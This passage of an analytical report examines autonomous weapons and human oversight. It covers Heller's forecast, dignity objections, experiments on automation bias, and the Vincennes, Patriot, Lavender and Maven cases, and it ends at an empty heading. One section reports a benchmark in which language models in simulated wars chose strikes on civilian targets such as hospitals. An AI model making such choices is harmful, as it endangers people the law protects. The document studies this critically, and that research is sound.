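Heller cites experiments to support his claim about soldiers, but his claim about machines is a forecast. The accuracy figures he gives for machines come mostly from civilian products. A Chinese company's system sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy, and a security product could recognise some types of weapon with nearly 95 per cent certainty. Neither figure measures how well a machine would do against an enemy trying to deceive it.

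When few people are armed, a detector with 95 per cent accuracy can still be wrong about most of the people it flags as armed. Suppose it is right 95 per cent of the time about armed and unarmed people alike, and 20 of the 2,000 people in a district carry weapons. It will correctly flag 19 of those 20, but it will also flag 99 of the 1,980 unarmed people, so about five in six of the people it flags will be unarmed. Heller lists the neglect of such base rates among the failings of human commanders, but a general buying a machine can make the same mistake.

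According to the ICRC, armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles and warships, in places without civilians, and an operator supervises almost all of them. A good record in those conditions is weak evidence that a weapon would perform well in a crowded street.

A more direct test, published in October 2025, used large language models, which armed forces are considering for planning and decision support. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested three of them in simulated air conflicts. In each run, one model played six unnamed countries for 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Half of these were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets and five on dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations. Drinkall ran each model 30 times, with ten runs set in each of three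 regions: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

| Model | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run | Expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, early and late turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | Two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9, rising to 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4, rising to 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | One-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5, rising to 23.3 |

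The casualty figures are rough values that Drinkall took from past attacks, such as 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. They are useful for comparing the models but do not predict real deaths. The region made little difference. LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 were the only two models whose numbers of civilian strikes differed by a statistically clear margin.

A run allowed up to 252 actions (three per turn for each of six countries over 14 turns), and even LLaMA-3.1 struck civilian targets in only a small share of them. But the menu named every target, including a hospital and a refugee camp, so the models did not mistake them for something else and better sensors would not have prevented the strikes. Heller's argument is mostly about recognizing targets correctly, while the failure here was in choosing which ones to strike.

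The benchmark does not refute him, however. Drinkall had no human players for comparison and acknowledged that a menu in which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression. The models were general-purpose products that newer ones have since replaced. A simple weapon that attacks only radars also cannot choose to attack a refugee camp. The results do show that capability alone does not ensure that a model will respect the law, so someone has to design and test for that.

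Heller's forecast is also more plausible now because AI has advanced much faster than he expected. In 2023 he thought machine common sense would probably require artificial general intelligence, which he put decades away. To confirm the forecast, researchers would need to have soldiers and machines judge the same scenes under the same conditions, including some designed to deceive them.

The war in Ukraine has not provided such a comparison. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier, and another autonomous attack that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the Bakhmut swarm, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". A weapon that kills everything in an area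 spares civilians only if they are somewhere else, so the swarm's success near Bakhmut is no evidence that it could tell civilians from soldiers.

### The objection from dignity

Better performance would not satisfy someone who objects in principle to killing by machine. Heyns held that even if a machine is more accurate than people, it cannot do justice to the gravity of using force, and that each time "a human being should decide afresh whether to cross that threshold".

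The argument starts from the idea that every person, including an enemy soldier, has a worth that others must recognise even when they may lawfully kill that person. A machine can match a body to a target profile, but it cannot understand what it means for someone to die, weigh that life against a military aim or answer for taking it. If no human considers that particular person either, the attacker treats them as an object. This holds even if the machine is perfectly accurate, because it still cannot recognise the worth of the person it kills.

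António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" in July 2026 (Hale, 2026, *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped*). The ICRC's blog article *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (3 December 2026) called for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, less than two weeks after the Review Conference in Geneva had put off the question of binding rules.

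The ICRC gave its reasons in a set of questions and answers before the conference, arguing that only humans can understand the intrinsic value of human life and that these weapons would reduce people to "data points". It also compared them with anti-personnel landmines, which armed forces could in theory use lawfully but overwhelmingly have not. The landmine argument is about results, so a weapon's excellent record of sparing civilians could in principle rebut it, but not the argument about the value of life.

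### Heller's answer

Heller's main reply is that the dignity argument would condemn much of modern warfare. A B-52 crew bombing from 25,000 feet does not see the people below as individuals. Soldiers have long used barrage fire, which covers an area rather than a particular target. Since the early 1960s, navies have had the Mark 46, a torpedo that seeks out any submarine within range. In what the United States calls signature strikes, drone crews kill men whose behaviour fits a pattern, without knowing who they are.

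This shows that anyone who objects to anonymous killing by machines must also object to it when people do it. But someone who makes the dignity argument could condemn the other practices too, and many people have condemned signature strikes. The B-52 is also a weaker comparison than it seems. The crew may know nothing about the people in the building, but somebody has usually chosen that building and considered who might be inside. Barrage fire and the torpedo are better examples for Heller because, as with the Harpy, nobody has chosen the particular target.

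Heller also doubts that human killers show their victims the respect that the argument requires. Most soldiers in a firefight are trying to survive. One drone pilot told the writer Peter Singer that remote combat was "like a video game". Heller thinks some victims might prefer a machine, because it would not kill out of racial or religious hatred and they would not have to plead with a person who could show mercy but refused. An accurate weapon might also kill more quickly than a bayonet or a badly aimed bullet.

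Heller maintains that critics greatly exaggerate the responsibility gap for deaths caused by autonomous weapons, and that soldiers and these weapons do not differ significantly in criminal responsibility. But a court cannot try a weapon as it can a soldier, and Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that it might convict nobody in the case of the Harpy that strikes a radar beside a school.

Heller accepts that some people would reject autonomous weapons even if they saved many lives, and he writes that "there is no way to rebut such arguments". He thinks few people would keep this view if they had to choose between a bad human who would kill an innocent person and a machine that would not. He is probably right about that choice, but it assumes that the machine is better, which is still a prediction.

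### Judging by outcomes or by agency

Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations at Southampton, submitted *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems* as evidence to the British parliamentary inquiry in 2023. It distinguishes people who judge by outcomes from those who judge by agency. People who focus on outcomes ask how many unjust deaths a weapon causes, and are more willing to let AI make decisions if that number falls. People who focus on agency think that only humans can make moral decisions, so they want humans to make them regardless of how many unjust deaths result.

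Enemark himself leans towards agency. A sensor can detect a rifle-shaped object, but moral discrimination also involves judging who is carrying it and why. He worries about what soldiers would lose if machines took over their decisions. Soldiers have sometimes spared an enemy they were allowed to kill, or disobeyed an order because it was wrong. Heller answers that compassion is irrelevant to obeying the law and sometimes does harm, and that the harm from anger and stress far outweighs its benefits. This is a good answer if we judge decisions by how many killings are lawful or unlawful, but it doesn't address Enemark's point, because a soldier who spares a lawful target does more than the law requires.

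Judging by outcomes does not always favour machines either. Enemark objects that supporters of machine decisions take the record of human failure as the benchmark and ignore how much people might improve. By that standard, armies could accept worse machines if soldiers' conduct got worse. He also warns that faster attacks and counterattacks could escalate wars before people understood what was happening.

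A related objection, which Heller himself finds the most persuasive, is that democracies may go to war more readily if machines reduce the deaths of their own soldiers. He adds that fewer civilian deaths could have the same effect. If autonomous weapons halved the number of civilians killed in each war but tripled the number of wars, total civilian deaths would rise by 50%. Heller replies that most weapons of the past century have also made war easier to start.

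## Experiments on people deciding with machine advice

Whether a person should check a machine's decisions depends partly on what people do when a machine advises them. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect the person to catch the software's mistakes. Davidovic suspects that after enough testing and training, the person will find it hard to disagree with the machine. Researchers can test this by having someone answer a question, see advice and then answer again. Because the researchers know the right answer and choose the advice, they can count how often people follow wrong advice (automation bias) or reject right advice (algorithm aversion).

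The results seem to conflict. American students changed their minds most of the time when a robot randomly disagreed with them, while Israeli military personnel were warier of software than of human intelligence officers. The conflict comes partly from differences in what the studies counted as a mistake, and partly from differences in how good the participants and the advice were.

### When advice helps

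Suppose a question has only two possible answers, such as friend or enemy. A person working alone is right in a share h of cases, and the machine's advice is right in a share a. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and the person switches to the advice at a rate r if it is right and w if it is wrong. Assume that people keep their answer when the advice agrees with it, and that the person and the machine err independently.

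| First answer | Advice | Share of cases | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | ha | The person stays right |
| Right | Wrong | h(1 − a) | The person switches and becomes wrong at rate w |
| Wrong | Right | (1 − h)a | The person switches and becomes right at rate r |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − h)(1 − a) | The person stays wrong |

The change in accuracy is the share of errors that the advice corrects, minus the share that it causes:

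gain = r(1 − h)a − wh(1 − a)

If people switch at the same rate s whether the advice is right or wrong, the gain becomes s(a − h). The formula is this report's own calculation, not a result from any of the experiments.

If someone who is right 70% of the time receives advice that is right 50% of the time, and follows it in two-thirds of disagreements, their accuracy falls by two-thirds of the 20-point difference, to about 57%. If the advice is instead right 90% of the time and they follow it in half of disagreements, their accuracy rises by 10 points to 80%, which is still below the 90% the machine would have scored alone.

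The second case gives a numerical example of Davidovic's argument against keeping a person in the loop for safety. If the person accepts right and wrong corrections at the same rate, the pair's accuracy always lies between the person's and the machine's, so it can never exceed the better of the two. The pair can do better only if the person can tell good advice from bad. If the person in this case accepted 90% of the right corrections and only 30% of the wrong ones, the pair would be right 92% of the time.

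General suspicion of machines would not achieve this, because it lowers both r and w. Lowering both helps when the machine is worse than the person and hurts when the machine is better.

The machine's and the person's errors are often correlated. For example, smoke might hide a vehicle from both the software and the person watching the video. The formula s(a − h) still holds, because the share of cases in which only the machine is right, minus the share in which only the person is right, is always a − h. But the two disagree less often, so someone who is good at spotting bad advice has fewer chances to use that skill.

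Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Mistaking a soldier for a civilian counts the same as mistaking a civilian for a soldier, although only the second is likely to kill someone the law protects.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), about 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice pictures, respondents had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more. In most rounds, they then read an identification from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether this advice was right.

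People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice in an estimated 20% of rounds. The estimate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. The 16% is less certain than the other figures because few respondents were near the top of the scale.

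A bigger limitation is that these percentages count every change of answer, whether it was a mistake or a correction. The share of switches that went to the right answer is a better measure of whether people could tell good advice from bad. Among respondents who had done badly during practice, that share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

For *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They based their main results on only the easier rounds, in which a careful viewer could check the advice against the picture.

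| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Adjusted estimate for rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have been wrong in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 258. The cadets followed wrong advice in 20 rounds, which is 7.8% of 258, and the same calculation for the civilians gives 18.0%.

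These are close to the adjusted estimates, which come from a regression on 870 rounds with wrong advice. The regression controls for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI, and trust in AI. The adjusted estimates are the better measure of automation bias because they show how often people follow wrong advice.

A more serious problem is that most of the rounds counted as algorithm aversion were almost certainly ones in which the cadet was already right and agreed with the advice. Kahn and colleagues counted a round as aversion if the advice was right and the person did not switch to it. About 258 of the cadets' rounds should have had right advice, and 229 of these were counted as aversion. If cadets had stuck to a wrong answer in all 229, their first answers would have been wrong in at least 89% of the rounds with right advice. Yet they had got 77% right in practice.

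The civilians' figure has the same flaw. These counts therefore do not support the paper's conclusions that cadets and civilians were about equally averse to algorithms and that aversion was much more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. A proper measure would count only people who started with a wrong answer and then received correct advice.

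The finding that cadets showed less automation bias still holds, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI may explain it, but accept that they cannot prove this. Their regression gives the idea little support, because neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The groups also differed in other ways, since the cadets took the test in 2025 at one American academy and the civilians took it in 2022 in nine countries.

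The cadets were also much better at the task. The civilians got only 52% right in practice, close to chance. Someone who is guessing loses nothing on average by following advice that is also right half the time, since the formula gives a gain of zero when h and a are equal. Practice scores did not predict automation bias in the regression either, but they came from only five pictures and so measure skill crudely.

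The cadets did seem to show good judgment about testing. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser, human or machine, had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way. The description made little difference to the civilians. In the experiment, it didn't indicate whether the advice was right, but it would in an army that tested its systems honestly.

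No army would knowingly field a system that was wrong half the time, and people may behave differently with a more accurate one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A cadet who resists advice from an unreliable system might check a reliable one less carefully and miss the rare errors that an operator is there to catch. The experiment also could not show whether people overlook a danger because the software gives no alert.

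### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, told participants that they were deciding whether people would live or die. Each participant controlled a simulated armed drone that visited 12 sites. At each site, eight aerial pictures appeared in succession for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had. After the participant answered, a robot gave its opinion. The participant then answered again and either fired a missile or withdrew.

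To encourage participants to take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them images of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. The robot warned participants that it could be wrong and that the final decision was theirs. The researchers did not tell them that the robot would agree or disagree at random.

When the robot disagreed, the 135 students in the first experiment reversed their answers 58.3% of the time. The 423 online participants in the second reversed theirs 67.3% of the time. The robot's appearance made little difference. A box-like machine that gave its advice as text changed people's minds in 65.1% of disagreements, and an expressive humanoid did so in 67.9%. The students' first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but when the robot disagreed, only 53.8% of their second answers were right. The online group's accuracy fell from 65.0%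 to 41.3%.

UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), rounded this to a fall from about 70% to about 50%. It didn't mention that the fall applied only to the half of trials in which the robot disagreed. In the other half, people kept their answer about 98% of the time, so their accuracy can hardly have changed. Over all trials, accuracy therefore fell by only about 9 points for the students, to roughly 63%, and about 12 points for the online group, to roughly 53%. The worked case with coin-toss advice uses similar numbers and gives 57%.

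Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. The advice was worthless, but participants had little chance of finding that out because they never learned whether their answers were right. The number of disagreements also revealed little about the robot's accuracy. The robot disagreed six times in 12, while a partner that was right 90% of the time would disagree about four times in 12 with someone who was right 70% of the time. Participants also rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100, and it is not foolish for someone who barely remembers a picture to listen to a machine that says it can process such images.

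In the press release, Holbrook recommended "a healthy skepticism about AI". Scepticism would have helped in this experiment, where the robot did worse than the people, but it would have made their decisions worse if the robot had been right 90% of the time.

The robot's agreement also made people about 16 points more confident in their answer, although it agreed or disagreed at random. An operator with a mistaken first impression could become surer of it in the same way, and a study that counts only changed answers would not detect this.

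More encouragingly, people were less likely to change their answer if they had first identified the target as a civilian than if they had identified it as an enemy. This suggests some reluctance to kill on a machine's advice. But it is weak evidence about combat, because nobody was in danger and Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military target identification.

Participants always answered before they heard the robot's opinion, the order Christen and colleagues recommend for people working with AI. They still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. They might have deferred even more if the robot had gone first, but the experiment did not test that.

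Holbrook and colleagues suggest measures that make people think harder, such as requiring them to deliberate before the advice appears or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures like these reduced overtrust among people planning healthy meals. In combat, there may again be too little time for such measures.

### Military personnel deciding whether to strike

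*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, comes closer to real targeting. The researchers built a replica of a decision-support system that armed forces have used for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. A co-author of what appears to be the same study wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system.

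The Carnegie article also rightly objects that people often make claims about automation bias in targeting without evidence. This experiment is the best evidence so far on people who might do the job, and it counts against the assumption that they will approve whatever software proposes.

Distrusting a recommendation to strike is a mistake only if the recommendation was right. When software proposes an attack that would kill many civilians, both the law and the campaigners call for the operator to hesitate.

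Comparing approval rates for two sources also shows only which one people trust more, not whether they trust both too much. Suppose officers approved 90% of the unlawful strikes that a colleague proposed and 80% of those that software proposed. They would look averse to algorithms even though they approved most of the unlawful strikes the software proposed. Detecting automation bias or algorithm aversion in the strict sense requires a test with both good and bad recommendations.

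The researchers also found that "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. The second effect matters more for the improvement standard. An explanation helps if it increases people's acceptance of right advice more than their acceptance of wrong advice, but one that only made the software more convincing would increase both. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that people do best when a system is designed to make them verify its advice independently, and that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

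An Australian project tested something very close to the improvement standard. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, studied software that finds objects on a screen and labels them as people, vehicles or buildings. They could find little evidence for the common assumption that such labels reduce errors and improve ethical decisions in battle. In 2024 they showed participants simulated battlefield scenes, with or without labels from a commercial system called Athena AI, and had them choose whether to shoot.

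In fairly simple scenes, where people felt confident about what they saw, the labels had no significant effect on their choices. The researchers concluded that some ethical worry about vision AI is premature and some optimism may be unfounded.

The most likely explanation is that the label "person" adds no information when you can already see a person. Advice that always matches your own judgment can't change your answer, for better or worse. Labels would add more information at night or through smoke, but wrong labels would also be harder to notice, so they could either improve or worsen decisions. A non-significant result also does not rule out an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

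### Advice on a moral choice

Most of the evidence so far concerns identification, such as whether an aircraft is friendly or which symbol a picture carried. These questions suit experiments because they have a right answer, and mistakes about them can kill people. But an officer who correctly identifies a family in a building must still decide whether an attack would harm them excessively. Someone who is good at recognising aircraft, with or without software, may be no better than anyone else at making that decision.

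*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) describes a test of moral choice with 62 American military cadets. For three months the cadets worked on command-and-control exercises with an adviser who helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. For 41 cadets the adviser was a robot with a humanlike face, and for the other 21 a person. Each cadet then faced a war dilemma with five options: sacrifice all the soldiers to save all the civilians, do the reverse, or choose one of three compromises in between.

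The cadets first chose without advice, and 61% picked a compromise. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which in this dilemma favoured sacrificing the civilians, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. Next, the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths even though more soldiers would die, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. Of the 30, 16 returned to their original choice and 14 ended with a different one. The robot was about as influential as the human adviser. After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by the robot changed their answer, compared with 10 of the 21 advised by the human.

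About half the cadets changed their answer about whose lives to sacrifice after one written recommendation, and nearly all of those changed it again when the recommendation was reversed. Their moral judgment may simply follow the latest advice, but the advice may also have reminded them of considerations they took seriously each time. In their written explanations, cadets mentioned outcomes, the duty to protect people and their personal values, as well as trust in their teammate.

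The experiment cannot show which of these happened. Every cadet received both recommendations in the same order. A group that answered the same question three times without advice would have shown how many people change their minds just because they are asked again.

It also cannot show whether the advice improved anyone's decision, because the dilemma has no agreed answer. Advice moved some cadets towards accepting more civilian deaths, and further advice moved most of them again. People who think soldiers should bear more risk than civilians would say the first change was for the worse, while people who count only total deaths would call it an improvement.

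The researchers recommend that a moral adviser present competing values together and make the trade-offs clear. This seems right, especially for a commander who would otherwise hear only one recommendation before acting.

### Deferring to advice or weighing its reasons

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to find out whether moral advice changes people's minds because they defer to the adviser or because the adviser's reasons persuade them. British adults considered everyday dilemmas. In one, somebody has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then discovers that it would sell for $300 online. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how far they favoured the selfish or the generous choice.

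In the first of three studies, 189 people read advice written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some believed it came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from a human with a doctorate in philosophy. Answers were roughly 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after generous advice. The supposed source made no significant difference to the answers, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

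The second study had 490 participants, who first tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI. The researchers had instructed it to give useless advice to half of them. For example, it suggested interpretive dance and potted plants to someone who asked about teammates not doing their share. People recognised that this version was bad, but its later advice on the main dilemma influenced them about as much as the same advice from the good version. These participants seemed to judge each piece of advice separately, whereas West Point cadets had paid attention to whether an adviser was well tested.

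The third study compared reasons directly. All 663 participants received a recommendation to take the selfish option, in one of three forms:

- Good reasons. The advice pointed out, for example, what the seller could do with an extra $100.
- No reasons. It made the recommendation and then neutrally restated the dilemma, so that the length was similar.
- Absurd reasons. It warned, for example, that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

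The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish choice, and adding good reasons did not make it significantly more persuasive. With absurd reasons, it moved people about 7 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check moral advice for obvious nonsense and, if they find none, defer to the recommendation itself.

Another possible explanation is that participants who received no reasons supplied the obvious ones themselves, since anyone can see that the main reason to sell for $300 is that it is more than $200. Good reasons might matter more if they pointed out something hard to see. However, Landes and colleagues report that Krügel and colleagues (2026) found a similar result using a dilemma about sacrificing some people to save others. Adding a short justification to ChatGPT's recommendation did not make it more persuasive.

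Participants who had read good reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink their answers, but their answers had moved no further than other participants' had. This is another sign that people's explanations are a poor guide to how they decided, including the explanations the military cadets wrote.

The result is also a problem for Erler and Müller's proposal that a moral adviser give a detailed justification for every recommendation. If Landes and colleagues are right, people will use the justifications to reject nonsense but often won't examine them further. Bad advice from a targeting system is more likely to be a plausible assessment that leaves something out than obvious nonsense, so people may still accept it.

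The explanations in *Black Box Warfare* did affect people's decisions, perhaps because they gave participants information about the recommendation that they could not have worked out themselves. For example, an officer cannot guess that the software classified a house as empty because nobody has used a phone there since morning. Once told, the officer might remember that the local network has been down since morning. Such an explanation gives people something to check, which the general moral reasons in the laptop dilemma did not.

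Researchers could test this by giving officers a mix of sound advice and advice with a plausible moral mistake. For example, one assessment might conclude that a strike was proportionate but omit the families on the second floor, whom the officer could find elsewhere in the file. Once military lawyers had agreed on which advice was sound, the researchers could measure r and w for moral decisions, as others have tried to do for aircraft. Accepting the sound advice much more often than the flawed advice would be good evidence that the officers were weighing the reasons. If they accepted both equally often, their decisions could be no better than those the officers or the software, whichever was more accurate, would make alone.

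## What oversight has amounted to in combat

Human oversight is harder to study in combat than in experiments, where researchers choose which advice is wrong. After a real attack, investigators have to reconstruct what the machine displayed, what people believed and where the mistake began, and they often keep their findings secret. The two best-documented cases come from air defence, where crews may have only minutes or seconds to decide. There is much less evidence about software that proposes targets on the ground.

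### The Vincennes and Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all of the roughly 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a weapon system that tracks many aircraft at once, but humans were fully in the loop. They decided whether to fire, and Captain Rogers turned the firing key himself.

The crew had little time, and Rogers decided to fire about seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected the airliner. They were also fighting Iranian gunboats, and one of the ship's guns had jammed. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. The airliner had taken off from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, it was flying towards the ship, and its pilots did not answer the crew's radio warnings.

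For the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's testimony with tapes that had recorded the ship's sensor data and its operators' button presses. The tapes showed an airliner climbing steadily inside its assigned corridor and transmitting the code that the control tower had given it, but the crew had believed that a fighter was diving at them.

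The first was a military transponder code that an operator briefly picked up and that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator announced that the aircraft was an F-14, but the airliner was not sending that code. The operator had aimed the receiver at the area around the airfield, and its range setting did not follow the airliner automatically, so it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

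The second was altitude. In the last minute, a petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. Medical specialists suggested that under stress he had interpreted what he saw as the attack he expected. The senior air-defence officer passed the report to Rogers without checking his own console. He testified that data "to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

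Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The official inquiry contradicts this. Aegis measured the aircraft's height and course correctly, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that it "was never advertised as being capable of identifying" types of aircraft, so the crew had no correct identification to reject. They trusted the altitude data too little, a single transponder reading too much, and each other most of all. Telling them to trust machines more, or less, would have fixed only one of these mistakes.

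Human judgment did delay the attack. Rogers had said he would fire at 20 miles, and his air-defence officer urged him to, but he waited because the ship had detected none of the radar emissions he would expect from a fighter. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight. Nobody used the extra time to check the aircraft's altitude, which the large screens in front of Rogers could not show.

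Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, given the other signs of danger and the few seconds left. If Crowe was right, an accurate report might not have saved the airliner. But according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the crew of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Sides was not in the gun battle, but it suggests that people could interpret the available information correctly.

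### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot, a ground-based missile-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft. They killed both crew members of a British Tornado in March and the pilot of an American F/A-18 on 2 April (FlightGlobal, 2004). Patriot's software had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile.

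The Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers, to find out what had gone wrong. In its public summary, the panel described Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic and wrote that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". This made sense for the heavy missile attacks Patriot's designers had in mind. But in 30 days of war, crews faced only nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

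Patriot crews shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, but of the eleven engagements the summary describes, two were against friendly aircraft. An operator who kept the ratio in mind would have had good reason to question an alarm, but training had made this less likely. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quoted an Army briefing that said Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft "have atrophied". Vallor's warning about deskilling concerned moral judgment, but these skills also declined through lack of practice.

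Scepticism alone might not have saved the aircrews, because operators had few ways to check a label they doubted. The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries were also poorly connected to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters. The panel recommended more operator control and recognised that this would require new software, displays and training.

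An operator who stopped to question every alarm might have spared the Tornado but let a missile through. Crews intercepted eight of the nine ballistic missiles and probably the ninth, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The case is still the clearest combat example of people trusting a machine too much, though the panel cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exactly why each incident happened.

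### Two accounts of Lavender

Israel has used a decision-support system called Lavender in Gaza to help identify suspected combatants. There are two competing accounts of what its human reviewers did. According to the first reports, Lavender generated potential targets and operators had only seconds to decide whether to strike. If so, the reviewers did little more than the person Asaro describes, who presses a button when a light comes on.

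Kahn and colleagues think this account was probably wrong. Citing a 2024 report by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the levels of confidence commanders would accept under Israel's rules of engagement. They say this cautiously, in a footnote, and do not address the wider controversy.

The accounts call for different remedies. An army could address short reviews by giving reviewers more time, but that might change very little if the threshold was too low. Suppose commanders accept anyone whom software rates at least 80% likely to be a fighter. Even if the ratings are accurate, one in five people rated 80% will not be a fighter. A reviewer could spend an hour confirming that a civilian's rating meets the threshold, apply the rule correctly, and still leave that civilian on the list. To remove the civilian, the reviewer would need other evidence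 and the authority to demand more certainty than the commander did.

Both accounts could be partly true. A lower threshold puts more names on the list, which leaves the same number of reviewers less time for each. People choose the threshold in advance, much like the limits Wood recommends, so if the later account is right, they controlled Lavender in that sense. Neither account provides the figures needed to judge whether the limit they set was defensible.

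### Maven in the war against Iran

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, the Maven programme's main software platform, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons.

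CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a platform that combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other sources on one map. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target. A user can select the target and compare the aircraft or weapons available to strike it by distance, fuel and time. The user then orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

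People therefore still check the labels, choose the target and the weapon, and give the order. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, insisted that humans approved the strikes, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. But a list of the decisions reserved for people doesn't show how carefully they made them.

The best-known measure of Maven's efficiency comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. This claim about staffing does not show that the smaller team caught as many mistakes, or how many people worked on targets in Iran. As a rough illustration, 2,000 people working around the clock on 1,000 targets a day would have 48 person-hours for each target, while 20 people would have about 29 person-minutes.

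People could use those minutes better than they used the hours. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software gathers the data, people could spend far more of their time on judgment. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no measurement of either. Commanders can also use the time they save to strike more targets, and CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

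### The school at Minab

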